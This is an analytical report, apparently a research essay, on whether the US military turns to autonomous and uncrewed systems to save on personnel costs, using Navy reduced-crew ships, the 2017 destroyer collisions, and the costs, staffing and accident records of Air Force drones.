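### What officials say they would give up

Hegseth said the money was for getting large numbers of systems quickly. He wanted hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones in 2026, millions in later years, and new companies competing to build them. He wanted cheap systems as an alternative to established contractors' expensive weapons. By Oliverio's account, he did not mention saving money on soldiers.

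Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was more specific about what the drones might replace. He said in June that if the $350 billion package failed, the department would make trade-offs against "exquisite weapons and systems", meaning the most advanced and expensive ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). He compared this to balancing any budget.

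On this account, a cheap machine replaces an expensive one, and the relevant saving is the price of a missile or a fighter. Similarly, CBO found that 79 percent of the $113 billion in 2025 reconciliation money that the department included in its 2026 request went to developing and buying equipment, while regular funding for equipment fell. Only $0.7 billion went to the personnel accounts.

Buying fewer fighters could still reduce personnel indirectly, because the Air Force would eventually need fewer pilots, whose posts are the most expensive to fill. Michael was also trying to persuade Congress to pass the package, and he may have thought that threatening popular weapons was the best way to do it. His remark is good evidence of where the department would look first for money, but weaker evidence of what it would cut over ten years.

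Officials may also avoid mentioning savings on personnel because they are unpopular. Congress repealed one attempt to slow the growth of military pensions a month after passing it, and mostly rejected higher fees for military health care. But defence leaders complained openly about personnel costs in the early 2010s, and made compensation savings a major theme of their 2014 strategy review. Their silence in 2026 is therefore stronger evidence that they are not spending on autonomy to reduce personnel costs.

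### The crowding-out debate of 2012 to 2015

The opposing case is strongest for those years. Compensation had just risen by 70 percent, the wars were winding down and the total budget was under pressure. CSBA estimated that personnel costs, including civilian employees and benefits, made up 45 percent of the department's non-war spending. In June 2012, 25 experts from ten think tanks signed an open letter urging Congress to slow the growth of military compensation. The 2014 CNAS report on robots came out of the same debate.

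Critics replied that personnel had not taken over the budget. Cancian agreed that the personnel accounts had stayed between 22 and 30 percent of the total over thirty years, but argued that this was because the department kept adapting. It cut active-duty posts, relied more on part-time reservists, hired contractors and bought more equipment per person. In Iraq in 2007, it had as many contractors as troops.

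In Cancian's example, if the personnel budget stays fixed and compensation grows by 2.5 percent a year, the services have to find $3.4 billion every year. They could cut 23,000 active-duty posts, which saves about $148,000 per post, or move 32,000 posts to the reserves. He thought they would do some of both and also cut operations and new equipment.

Higher pay makes machines more attractive compared with people, but it also leaves less money to buy them, which is a problem for the claim that spending on autonomy follows personnel costs. In the 2000s, the Navy and Air Force cut people to pay for new equipment, but rising compensation absorbed the savings and they didn't get the equipment. If personnel costs crowd out equipment purchases, the services would be expected to buy fewer autonomous systems unless they cut posts faster than pay rises.

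Cancian still believed that high personnel costs push the armed forces towards equipment, as they do private companies. His examples were drones and the Ford-class aircraft carrier, which the Navy justified partly by its smaller crew. Neither example shows officials accepting a machine that does the job worse than people.

The worst forecasts of the period did not come true. Work and Brimley projected that personnel would take as much as 46 percent of the base budget by 2021. CBO put military compensation at 27 percent of the department's budget in the 2024 request, down from 34 percent in 1980, and attributed the decline to the smaller force. The personnel accounts were about 20 percent of the 2026 request. These figures define personnel costs differently, but not by enough to explain the gap between the projection and the later shares.

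Of the two periods, 2012 to 2015 fits the claim better. Officials were then worried about personnel costs, said so and cut posts, though they did not buy autonomous systems on a large scale. In 2026 they are asking for far more autonomous systems, but there is little sign that personnel costs are the reason. They are also asking for higher pay and a force at least as large, out of a budget they hope to expand by hundreds of billions of dollars.

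### The limits of a single country's budget

Even a close match between compensation and autonomy spending could easily be a coincidence, because there are so few changes to compare. Compensation has had only two clear turning points since the draft ended, in the late 1990s and around 2010, and autonomy spending has had one very large jump.

The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan could also have raised both compensation and the number of drone patrols, even if neither affected the other. The wars made recruiting harder, which encouraged Congress to pay more, and they created demand for aircraft that could watch a road all day. Buying drones can also raise personnel costs, since the service has to train crews and pay them bonuses to stay.

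National totals also don't show the choices that matter. If the Army replaced guards with sensors and used their positions for cyber specialists, its end strength would not change. Spending totals don't measure how well the machines work either, since $16.9 billion of drones would look the same in a budget whether the drones were excellent or poor.

Comparing the services would be more informative. Cancian reports that people account for 45 percent of the Army's budget and 60 percent of the Marine Corps', so a general rise in pay should give those two services a stronger incentive to automate than it gives the Navy or Air Force. Comparing individual jobs would be better still, because a fighter pilot costs much more to replace than a guard. Analysts could test whether each service automates its expensive posts first, after allowing for how dangerous the work is and how easily a machine can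 do it.

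## Navy ships designed or run with smaller crews

The US Navy keeps records of crew size, repairs and accidents for each class of ship, which show more directly than budget totals whether it accepted worse results in order to employ fewer people. From 2001 it cut crews expressly to save on personnel, and no other use of automation and reorganisation for that purpose has left such a long record. The Navy still crewed these ships but asked fewer sailors, with some help from machines, to do the same work, so the record applies to autonomous systems only by analogy.

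### How the Navy calculates a crew

GAO's *Military Readiness* (2010) describes four steps in crewing a Navy ship. Analysts go aboard and calculate how many hours of work the ship's missions require at sea. A computer model converts those hours into a number of posts, called the requirement. The Navy then decides how many of those posts it can pay for. Last, it assigns the sailors it has available, who are usually fewer than the funded posts.

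In simplified form, the model does a division:

people required = hours of work × (1 + allowances) ÷ hours each sailor can work

One allowance adds time to a task for getting tools out and putting them away, and another adds time for fatigue and interruptions. In February 2002 the Navy raised the standard workweek at sea from 67 to 70 hours. It also cut the allowance for tools from 30 to 15 percent, and the one for fatigue and interruptions from 20 percent to between 2 and 8 percent.

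Suppose a ship has 10,000 hours of work a week and only the second allowance applies. With a 20 percent allowance and a 67-hour workweek, the ship needs 179 people. With a 5 percent allowance and a 70-hour workweek, it needs 150, which is 29 fewer people for the same amount of work. The real effect was probably smaller, since the allowances may not have applied to every kind of work, such as standing watch.

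GAO found no analysis of the kind required to support these changes. Navy officials said they had changed the standards to reduce the requirement to the number of posts they already funded, because ships had long managed with fewer people than the model specified. They also cited a 2001 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, but that study used data from a single ship and warned against using it to lengthen the workweek on others. The Naval Audit Service criticised the new standards in 2005, but the Navy kept them.

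### What "optimal manning" cut

The Navy had better evidence for the programme it called "optimal manning". In October 2001 it began trials on a cruiser, the *Mobile Bay*, and a destroyer, the *Milius*, to see whether changes in watch duties and better use of technology could reduce the work at sea. The Navy stopped posting lookouts on the port and starboard sides in typical conditions and merged several watch stations into one. Analysts studied the jobs to check that the ships kept their capabilities. In 2004 the Navy applied the results to its other cruisers and destroyers.

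The trials and the new standards together had a large effect on the average number of enlisted sailors per ship:

| | Cruiser, 2001 | Cruiser, 2009 | Destroyer, 2001 | Destroyer, 2009 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Required | 383 | 301 | 324 | 259 |
| Funded | 345 | 295 | 292 | 251 |
| Assigned to the ship | 342 | 291 | 290 | 240 |

In 2001 the average cruiser had 41 fewer sailors than required. By 2009 the shortfall was only 10, even though the average crew had shrunk by 51. The requirement had fallen by more than the crew had, so comparing the two would have shown an improvement.

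The trials also relied on the Navy's untested assumption that a ship has more work at sea than in port. Sailors on the 11 ships GAO visited said work in port was growing. They had to guard the ship against terrorist attack, and the repair shops ashore had shrunk and passed some of their work to the crews. Many sailors are also away on leave or courses while a ship is in port.

The crews told GAO that the cuts had damaged their ships. Destroyers could once take on supplies at two stations at the same time while sailing beside another vessel. With fewer people, they could run only one station, so a dangerous operation took longer.

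GAO looked for signs of this damage in the inspection results and found no clear trend. Inspectors judged 1 of 59 cruisers and destroyers unfit for sustained combat between 2003 and 2007, and 6 of 26 in 2008 and 2009. GAO thought these numbers were too small to support a conclusion, which seems slightly too cautious. If the chance of failing had stayed the same, at least six of the seven failures would fall in the last two years only about three times in a thousand. That figure overstates the evidence for a decline because the dividing year was chosen after seeing the results, and the inspectors may also have become stricter. However, ships had begun borrowing sailors to prepare for inspections, which would have hidden some of the decline.

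The accident data were less suggestive. Cruisers and destroyers had between one and seven serious accidents a year from 2001 to 2009, with no steady rise.

### Lower personnel costs and higher maintenance costs

In 2010 the Navy concluded that optimal manning had harmed the readiness of its ships, and it began restoring crews. GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) found that personnel costs had fallen for most classes of ship, but that higher maintenance costs had offset the savings. *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017), GAO's testimony to the Senate, gives the changes in average yearly cost per ship from the start of the programme to fiscal 2015. The last column adds the two changes.

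| Class | Personnel, millions of 2015 dollars | Maintenance, millions of 2015 dollars | Combined change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruisers | −0.7 | +12.7 | +12.0 |
| Destroyers | −0.6 | +9.3 | +8.7 |
| Amphibious assault ships | −10.8 | +14.7 | +3.9 |
| Dock landing ships | +0.8 | +8.8 | +9.6 |
| Aircraft carriers | −14.6 | +41.0 | +26.4 |

(GAO's data table has the word "percent" in the heading of its personnel column, but it gives millions of dollars as the unit for the whole table, and that reading fits the text.)

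The crew cuts may have caused only part of the increase in maintenance. Navy officials attributed it to smaller crews, longer deployments and other factors, and GAO did not isolate the effect of each. The Navy was also using its ships more heavily. The fleet shrank from 333 ships in 1998 to 277 in 2017, while the number deployed overseas stayed at about 100, so the share deployed rose from 30 to 36 percent.

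By 2009 the average destroyer had 50 fewer sailors. If a sailor cost the Navy $80,000 a year (a rough guess for 2015), the cuts saved about $4 million a year per ship, and they lost money only if they caused more than 43 percent of the $9.3 million increase in maintenance costs. That is possible, but GAO's figures don't establish it. Using the $0.6 million fall in personnel costs as the saving would lower the threshold to 6 percent, but that figure understates the saving because pay per sailor rose over the period and the Navy had put some sailors back by 2015.

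In GAO's podcast *The Size and Composition of Navy Ship Crews* (2017), John Pendleton, the official who gave the Senate testimony, says more bluntly that the Navy cut crews to save money but "it just didn't work out that way". His remark is fair about total costs, which rose, but it goes further than the audit did on what caused the rise.

Maintenance backlogs grew during the programme and kept growing afterwards. The later growth could mean that neglected ships stay expensive for years, or that the backlog had other causes all along. Either way, repairs overran on 107 of the 169 maintenance periods for cruisers and destroyers that GAO examined from fiscal 2011 to 2016. The Navy lost 6,603 days of operations to these delays, equivalent to losing three ships a year.

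### Putting sailors back

The 70-hour week lasted much longer than optimal manning. In 2014 a Navy study found that sailors were doing 90 hours of productive work a week and spending 108 hours on duty, against an allocation of 81. If those hours were typical of a destroyer with 240 enlisted sailors, its crew was doing the work of about 309 people on a 70-hour week. The Navy doesn't pay overtime, so the extra work added nothing to its personnel account, but the sailors got less sleep. The study noted that this could encourage a poor safety culture.

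The Navy revised its workload rules in January 2019, almost seventeen years after it lengthened the workweek. The new rules allow more time for training and other duties, and they count work in port. Under these rules, an Arleigh Burke destroyer, the Navy's main class, needs 32 more sailors, an increase of about 10 percent. An amphibious transport dock needs 23 more. If a sailor costs roughly as much as the sergeant, $102,000 a year, the additional 32 would cost about $3.3 million a year for each destroyer.

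Those are requirements, and raising them doesn't by itself add sailors to a ship. GAO's *Navy Maintenance* reported a Navy estimate that restoring crew levels would take four years. Progress is hard to check because the Navy's data counted some junior sailors as filling posts that require more senior people, according to GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2024). GAO's *Navy Ships* found that, as of November 2024, the Navy was still short of spare parts and qualified maintenance staff and continually had to defer maintenance.

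### The Littoral Combat Ship

Optimal manning removed people from existing ships, whereas the Navy planned from the start for a small crew on the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship for shallow coastal waters. According to GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2010), a core crew of 40 would run the ship, 15 more would operate its mission equipment and 23 would look after its aircraft. That made a total of 78, compared with about 172 on a frigate and about 254 on a destroyer. Automated systems would monitor the ship, and contractors ashore would do most of the maintenance.

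The plan itself offset some of the saving. Each sailor had to cover several jobs, so a firefighter, for example, also trained in engineering. GAO found that sailors in a sample of posts needed an average of 484 days of training before joining a crew. At the sergeant's rate, pay and related costs for that period come to about $135,000 per sailor. The Navy also planned to rotate three crews between two ships, so a core crew of 40 meant 60 sailors on the payroll for each ship.

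The first long overseas test was the *USS Freedom*'s ten-month deployment to Singapore in 2013. The Navy added people for the trip, but GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014) found that the crew still had a heavy workload and slept less than Navy standards require. Mechanical problems also kept the ship in port for some of its planned time at sea. In 2016 the Navy enlarged the core crew to 70, partly by merging it with the mission crew. The two groups had totalled 55, so the net increase was about 15 people.

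#### Moving the work to contractors

On most warships, the crew does routine jobs such as inspection, lubrication, cleaning and rust control. On the Littoral Combat Ship, contractors did these jobs during visits of about five days each month, according to GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2021). When a ship was abroad, the Navy paid to fly American contractors out, because US law generally bars foreign contractors from certain work on these ships. In 18 maintenance orders that GAO examined, estimated travel costs ranged from a few thousand dollars to over $1 million.

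The ships also use many commercial systems that no other Navy ship has. The Navy often lacked the technical data to maintain them, so it had to bring in the manufacturers, which could lengthen repairs. It later set up teams of its own personnel to take over some routine maintenance.

Maintenance averaged $21 million per ship per year, in 2019 dollars. If that continued, the class would cost over $13 billion more to maintain than the Navy had projected. The overrun is about $15 million per ship per year when spread over 35 ships and a planned life of 25 years.

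The original plan put 94 fewer people aboard than on a frigate. At $102,000 per person, this would save about $9.6 million a year, less than the overrun. At $215,000 per person, the cost to the whole government including veterans' benefits, it would save about $20 million a year. The small crew might then still have paid for itself, although the rotating crews would reduce the saving. These comparisons are rough and mix prices from different years, but they show that the result depends heavily on whose costs are included.

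The Navy's estimate of the cost of operating and supporting 35 ships over their lives rose from $38 billion in 2011 to over $60 billion by December 2018, both in 2019 dollars. In 2014, GAO calculated that the lifetime cost per ship per year was approaching, or might exceed, that of larger ships with bigger crews, including frigates. The defence department objected that its cost data were not comparable across types of ship. GAO agreed that such comparisons were difficult but maintained that this one was the best the data allowed.

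#### Missions and early retirement

The Navy bought littoral combat ships to hunt mines and submarines and to fight small surface craft, with a different equipment package for each job. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2022) found that the fleet had not demonstrated the capabilities it needed for its missions. Tests had raised doubts about whether the ship could defend itself, essential equipment failed too often, and the equipment packages were behind schedule. Until the Navy fixed these problems, the ships would need larger warships to protect them in combat.

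The small crew explains only part of this. Engine trouble ended the *Fort Worth*'s first deployment and stopped the *Milwaukee* from finishing its voyage from the shipyard to its home port. Several ships had problems with the gears that connect their engines. A larger crew might have caught some faults earlier, but it could not have fixed a bad gear design or delivered a minehunting package on time.

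The Navy planned to retire the first four ships in 2021, to reduce operating and maintenance costs "among other reasons". Two of them had served less than twelve years, under half of their planned life. The four ships differed considerably in design from the later ones and needed different maintenance, which made them expensive to keep. The Navy planned to keep operating the later ships, so the plan to retire these four does not show that it had given up on small crews.

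The Littoral Combat Ship comes closer than optimal manning to being a case where the Navy accepted poor performance to get smaller crews. In 2010 GAO recommended that the Navy assess the risks of its plans for people, training and maintenance before buying more ships, and the department partly agreed. By July 2014 the Navy had committed to 24 ships and had still not fully analysed those risks. It expected the ship to work and kept buying before it had the evidence, but it did not knowingly choose an inferior ship because sailors were expensive.

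#### The Zumwalt and the Ford

The Navy also wanted smaller crews on its next large destroyer, the DD(X), which became the Zumwalt class. GAO's *Military Personnel* (2003) compared four ship programmes and found that their goals for smaller crews varied greatly. The DD(X) stood out for its emphasis on designing the ship around its crew. Cancian noted that the Navy also justified the Ford-class carrier partly by its smaller crew.

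The evidence about these ships' costs is less specific. In 2020 GAO found that the Navy had underestimated the lifetime support costs of six shipbuilding programmes by $130 billion in total. That casts doubt on savings promised at the design stage in general, but the figure does not isolate the effect of crew size. Pendleton says in the podcast that crews tend to grow as the Navy gets to know a new ship, which is more directly relevant.

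### The 2017 collisions

On 17 June 2017 the destroyer *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship, the *ACX Crystal*, and seven sailors died. On 21 August another destroyer, the *John S. McCain*, collided with the tanker *Alnic MC* near Singapore, and ten died. Both destroyers were based in Japan. Critics of small crews often cite these collisions, and the investigations give their argument some support.

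#### Crewing

According to Navy Times' *Navy masking extent of manning shortfalls in the surface fleet* (2021), investigators found that the *Fitzgerald* and the rest of its squadron had gone for some time without vital quartermasters, the sailors who specialise in navigation. On the *McCain*, some of the sailors steering the ship had come from other vessels and had no training on its controls.

Both are failures to supply the right people. For example, a quartermaster's post can stay empty because the Navy is short of quartermasters or has sent them elsewhere. Optimal manning instead deleted posts. The two problems can add up, since a smaller crew has fewer people to cover for a missing one. World Ports' *GAO urges U.S. Navy to improve ship crewing data management* reports that the Navy had historically assigned fewer people than safe operation required, and that this contributed to both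 collisions.

#### Fatigue

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, cited the Navy's ineffective "fatigue mitigation" in the *Fitzgerald* collision, according to Stars and Stripes' *National Transportation Safety Board report echoes Navy's findings on Fitzgerald collision*. It also found that the Navy had no programme to manage fatigue aboard the *McCain*, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S. McCain Collision*.

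Fatigue is the most plausible way smaller crews could have led to the accidents. The Navy had known since 2014 that sailors were working 90 hours a week. But heavy schedules and poorly planned watches can also tire a full crew. Fatigue persisted after the collisions, and in 2021 GAO estimated that 67 percent of officers slept five hours or less a day.

#### Training

The Navy had also saved money on training. In 2003 it replaced a six-month course for new surface officers with computer discs to study aboard ship, followed by three weeks at a school ashore. Officials estimated that this saved about $50 million a year. Many ship's leaders told GAO that people taught by computer needed more instruction once they arrived, at a time when smaller crews left fewer people to give it. They said this years before the collisions, and it does not show how the officers on watch in 2017 had trained.

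The schedule for ships based in Japan was a more immediate problem. It allotted 67 percent of their time to deployment, 33 percent to maintenance and none to training, whereas cruisers and destroyers based in the United States had 26 percent for training. In January 2015, 7 percent of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews in Japan had expired. By June 2017, 37 percent had, including some for seamanship. The Navy deployed these ships so much because it wanted more of them at sea in the western Pacific, which it would have wanted whatever sailors cost.

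#### Bridge controls

Automation contributed directly to the *McCain* collision. The destroyer was overtaking the tanker in a busy channel when the destroyer's crew moved control of the propellers from one bridge station to another. The crew was steering in a backup manual mode. NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* explains that this mode let sailors at one station take control of the steering without the agreement of those at the other. Steering control moved by accident, and the crew thought the steering had failed.

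While the crew tried to recover, the port and starboard throttles were at different settings, so the propellers pushed unevenly. A brief rudder command from a separate steering compartment then added to the turn. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* concluded that the loss of control, the uneven thrust and the rudder command together brought the destroyer into the tanker's path. The board recommended that the Navy normally use the system's computer-assisted steering modes, which are more automated than the one the *McCain*'s crew had been using.

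Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* lists the bridge system's design among the failures, along with training, fatigue and oversight. A larger crew would not have made the controls less confusing, although sailors who understood them might have recovered in time to avoid the collision.

#### How much to blame on saving money

The U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) blamed the year's accidents on basic failures to plan and navigate safely, and on headquarters sending out ships that were not ready. It described "can do" commanders who took on more missions than their ships could safely handle and trusted past decisions because nothing had gone wrong yet. According to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Releases Post-Collision Review* (2017), the review also linked the decline in readiness to optimal manning, the longer workweek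 and the training cuts.

Saving on personnel was therefore one of several reasons the surface fleet was tired and poorly trained. It cannot explain the pace of operations, the watch teams' mistakes, the bridge design or the *ACX Crystal*'s failure to avoid the *Fitzgerald*. By 2017 the Navy had also been restoring crew sizes for seven years. Calculating expected harm as set out earlier would require knowing how much smaller crews raised the chance of an accident, and the investigations' findings do not include that figure.

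### Where the work went

When the Navy reduces a crew, it can easily calculate the personnel saving by multiplying the number of posts cut by the cost of each. Planners can include this saving in a ship's cost estimate before the ship is built. The work those sailors did is harder to track. Some of it disappears, as when a ship stops posting lookouts in conditions where they add little. The rest still has to be done, and its cost often appears later under budget headings that nobody compares with the original saving.

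| Work the crew used to do | Who did it afterwards | Where the cost appeared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine maintenance on a small warship | Contractors, on monthly visits | Maintenance contracts and travel |
| Preparing for inspections | Sailors from other ships and bases | Those units' own work |
| Jobs that junior sailors had done alone | Senior enlisted sailors | Less time for their own duties |
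| General workload at sea and in port | The remaining crew | Unpaid hours and lost sleep |
| Repairs that the crew could not get to | Shipyards, sometimes years later | Maintenance budget and days out of service |

Only the items in the first and last rows lead to bills that an accountant would readily notice. The shipyard bill may arrive so late that it looks like the ordinary cost of an ageing ship.

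Navy procedures make the problem worse. CNA, a research organisation that works for the Navy, found that the analysts who set crew requirements treated a ship's technology as fixed and used decades-old assumptions about working hours. Separate offices decided on technology and manpower, and the Navy had incomplete measures of how crew size affected safety and readiness. The office that designs a ship for 40 people can therefore claim the saving without having to show that 40 people can keep the ship running.

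Leaving veterans' benefits out of the calculation discourages automation. Leaving out the maintenance that sailors do has the opposite effect, because it makes sailors look too expensive for what they contribute, and it can lead a service to accept a worse ship that everyone involved thinks is just as good.

The Navy began restoring crews nine years after the first trials and enlarged the Littoral Combat Ship's crew after one long deployment and several breakdowns. It was much slower to correct the calculation behind the cuts. When GAO criticised the unverified workload standards in 2010, the defence department agreed to check them. The following year, the Navy's report to Congress on crew size and readiness still relied on unverified data, according to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2011). The 70-hour week remained the planning standard for another eight years.

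## Remotely piloted aircraft and the people they still need

The Navy's small-crew ships still had sailors aboard, but the Air Force has three aircraft that fly with no one aboard: the MQ-1 Predator, its larger successor the MQ-9 Reaper, and the high-flying RQ-4 Global Hawk. The Air Force has flown all three heavily since the 2000s, so their staffing should show whether taking the pilot out of an aircraft removes people from the payroll.

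### 108 people to keep one aircraft on watch

The Air Force staffs its Predators and Reapers by the combat line, a group of four aircraft with enough people to keep at least one over a target at all hours. CSIS counts about 108 people in a typical line.

| Group | Pilots | Sensor operators | Others | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mission control element | 10 | 10 | 29 | 49 |
| Launch and recovery element | 3 | 3 | 53 | 59 |
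| **Whole line** | **13** | **13** | **82** | **108** |

The mission control element usually works from a base in the United States and flies the aircraft by satellite. A flight can last 16 hours or more, so pilots and sensor operators work in shifts, alongside mission coordinators.

The launch and recovery element, a crew at the overseas airfield, handles takeoff and landing over a direct radio link. Satellite control is too slow for landing by hand, because a signal takes about half a second to travel from the ground station to the aircraft and back. The crew stays on standby during the flight in case the aircraft comes back early, so at least two pilots and two sensor operators are on duty for each aircraft on watch. Mechanics work at the airfield too. Maintainers make up more than half of the line's 108 people, and their work is much the same wherever the pilot sits.

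If ten pilots shared one seat around the clock, each would fly about 17 hours a week. With a fifth of the posts empty, as in 2019, the other eight would each fly 21 hours. Norton (2016) explains in *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* that the ten-to-one ratio also has to cover leave, days off, office duties and professional education. Norton, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, wrote the study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon.

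Crews still had too little time to train, and in January 2017 the Air Force approved regular breaks from combat flying. GAO found in 2020 that the service aimed to have enough crew for those breaks by 2024 but did not track its progress. Such breaks raise the number of people needed per line.

The Air Force could have staffed its drone squadrons with fewer people. In 2009 it said that the staffing models for crewed aircraft also suited uncrewed ones, and it built the squadrons on those models.

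Even so, a line uses fewer aircrew than some crewed aircraft would need for the same coverage. Norton suggests thinking of the 20 pilots and sensor operators in the control element as a single crew that works around the clock. An AC-130H gunship flies with a crew of 14, so ten gunship crews, the same number as in a Reaper line's control element, would total 140 people.

None of these figures includes the analysts who study the video and other data the aircraft collect. CSIS leaves them out because a crewed aircraft flying the same sensors for the same hours would create the same amount of work for them. That is the right way to compare two aircraft, but a calculation of how the payroll changed has to include the analysts, because the Air Force flew its drones for far more hours than its crewed surveillance aircraft and needed people to study the data.

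### Cheaper hours, and many more of them

CSIS analysed the Air Force's ownership-cost records for fiscal years 2010 to 2017. A Predator cost about as much in personnel each year as an F-16 fighter, and a Reaper about as much as an F-22, but both were cheap per flight hour because they flew so much. Predators peaked at more than 1,300 hours a year each and Reapers at almost 1,500, while most crewed surveillance aircraft flew between 400 and 800.

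Personnel costs hardly change with the number of hours flown, so each extra hour lowers the personnel cost per hour. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, an Air Force officer named Montgomery told reporters that a wing of 72 F-16s flies about 15,000 hours a year in combat. That is about 208 hours per aircraft. If a Predator had the same yearly personnel cost as one of those F-16s but flew 1,300 hours, its personnel cost per hour would be about a sixth of the F-16's.

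Personnel costs per hour were also lower for drones than for crewed surveillance aircraft, although the comparison probably understates the drones' costs. The crewed types that CSIS found most expensive, such as the E-8 and E-3, are large aircraft with big crews, which Norton puts at between 21 and 34 people for the E-8C. Some of those people probably interpret radar data during the flight. For drones, analysts do that work, and CSIS did not count them. The CSIS figures cover only military and civilian personnel, so they also omit the contractors who did much of the maintenance on drones deployed overseas.

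Crewed aircraft can also fly long hours. The MC-12, the small turboprop that did well in Moreau's comparison, flew more than 1,500 hours per aircraft annually for a few years.

The Air Force's total flying hours rose sharply; had they stayed roughly constant, lower personnel costs per hour would have reduced the payroll. From 2010 to 2017, a fleet of just over 30 crewed U-2 spy planes kept flying 16,000 to 17,000 hours a year, even though their work overlaps heavily with the Global Hawk's. By 2015, 37 Global Hawks were flying more than 32,000 hours on top of that, roughly tripling the total. The Air Force even tried to cancel part of the Global Hawk fleet and keep the U-2.

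Predators and Reapers followed the same pattern on a larger scale. In 2017 they flew 385,000 hours, about six times as many as all the Air Force's crewed surveillance aircraft combined.

Commanders had wanted more surveillance than the crewed fleet could supply, and they used the new capacity as soon as it arrived. Hoehn, Sayler and DeVine note in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2022), a Congressional Research Service report, that demand grew as the department bought more drones. At 108 people per line, going from 33 round-the-clock patrols in 2008 to 60 in 2015 would have taken about 2,900 more people, not counting analysts. A crewed fleet flying the same hours might well have needed even more. But the Air Force would probably never have bought a crewed fleet that size, so any such saving did not lower the personnel budget.

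The CSIS brief's finding that drones had not reduced overall personnel costs is unlikely to help General Atomics, a drone maker that helped fund the brief, sell its aircraft. The funding is therefore less of a concern here than it would be for a favourable finding.

It also seems unlikely that the Air Force acquired these aircraft to save on personnel. CSIS attributes the acquisition more to operational necessity than to planning, and cites former defence secretary Robert Gates, who recalled in his memoir that the service was slow to embrace the Predator. If the Air Force had seen drones as a way to cut its wage bill, it would have had a reason to adopt them quickly.

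### The Global Hawk and the P-8

The Air Force's cost records cover the cost of running an aircraft but not of buying it. The Congressional Budget Office's 2021 report *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* includes both costs in comparing the Global Hawk with the P-8, a crewed Navy patrol aircraft. *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft*, a post on the defence procurement blog Acquisition Talk, quotes the detailed figures. In the table, purchase cost per hour is the hourly life-cycle cost minus the hourly operating and support cost, and lifetime hours are the purchase price divided by the purchase cost per hour.

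| | RQ-4 Global Hawk (uncrewed) | P-8 (crewed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating and support cost per flying hour | $18,700 | $29,900 |
| Purchase cost per flying hour | $16,500 | $12,400 |
| **Life-cycle cost per flying hour** | **$35,200** | **$42,300** |
| Purchase price per aircraft | $239 million | $307 million |
| Flying hours per year | 945 | 589 |
| Implied flying hours over its life | 14,500 | 24,800 |

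The Global Hawk costs $11,200 less per hour to run than the P-8, a saving of 38 percent. Including the purchase price reduces the saving to $7,100 per hour, or 17 percent. The Global Hawk is cheaper to buy, but CBO expected each one to fly far fewer hours over its life, so its purchase price per flying hour is $4,100 higher.

Some of the drop from 38 to 17 percent occurs because adding purchase costs makes the total larger. If both aircraft cost $12,400 per hour to buy, the saving would still be $11,200, but it would be only 26 percent of the total. The Global Hawk's shorter life accounts for the rest of the drop.

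Accidents are one reason for the Global Hawk's shorter life. The fleet lost 23 aircraft per million flying hours between 1994 and 2019, while the Navy had lost no P-8s by the time of the comparison. If CBO built the historical loss rate into its estimate, an average life of 14,500 hours implies a planned life of about 17,600 hours, with a third of the aircraft crashing before they reach it. Without those crashes, the purchase cost would be about $13,600 per flying hour and the life-cycle saving about 24 percent. On these assumptions, accidents add roughly $2,900 per hour to the purchase cost, which offsets part of the $11,200 per hour that the Global Hawk saves in running costs.

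How much worse a machine the buyer should accept depends on which costs are counted. On running costs alone, an hour of Global Hawk flying is good value if it is worth at least 62 percent of an hour of P-8 flying. Including the purchase price and the Global Hawk's short service life raises the threshold to 83 percent. An official who looks only at the operating budget could therefore accept a machine that performs too poorly to justify its full cost.

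These figures don't show whether the Global Hawk meets the 83 percent threshold, because the two aircraft do different jobs. The P-8 hunts submarines and can carry much more equipment than the Global Hawk, whose payload is 3,000 pounds. The Global Hawk stays up longer and puts no crew at risk of death or capture. CBO says that having people aboard may make some missions more likely to succeed. The P-8 was also early in its service life, and its running costs may rise as it ages, which would make the cost comparison more favorable to the Global Hawk.

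Acquisition Talk suggests the crewed E-11A and the EQ-4B, a Global Hawk variant, as a closer match. Both carried the same equipment for relaying radio messages between troops in mountainous country, so comparing their costs would be more informative than comparing those of a spy plane and a submarine hunter. Hoehn and colleagues report that the Air Force retired the EQ-4 in fiscal 2021.

### The accident record

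The US military calls its most serious accidents Class A mishaps. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* defines them as accidents that kill or permanently disable someone, cost at least $2.5 million, or destroy an aircraft. The rates below come from Air Force data. Montgomery described the Predator rate only as an accident rate.

| Aircraft | Accidents per 100,000 flying hours |
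| --- | --- |
| Predator, when the fleet flew about 150,000 hours a year | 6.6 |
| All uncrewed aircraft, fiscal 2016 | 3.58 |
| Reaper, fiscal 2017 | 1.4 |
| All uncrewed aircraft, fiscal 2023 | 2.91 |
| All crewed aircraft, fiscal 2023 | 1.18 |

The Reaper's rate is based on four Class A mishaps in 292,000 flight hours, according to Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018), which reports that the hours were a record and the rate was the Reaper's lowest up to then. All three types had high mishap rates when they entered service, but the rates fell sharply as crews gained practice and then levelled out.

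The Global Hawk improved too, with one Class A mishap between fiscal 2012 and 2017. If its flying rose steadily from about 11,000 to 32,000 hours a year over that period, about three crashes would be expected at the long-run loss rate. Even at that rate, the chance of one or none would be about a fifth, so the record is only modest evidence that CBO's historical average was too pessimistic for the later fleet.

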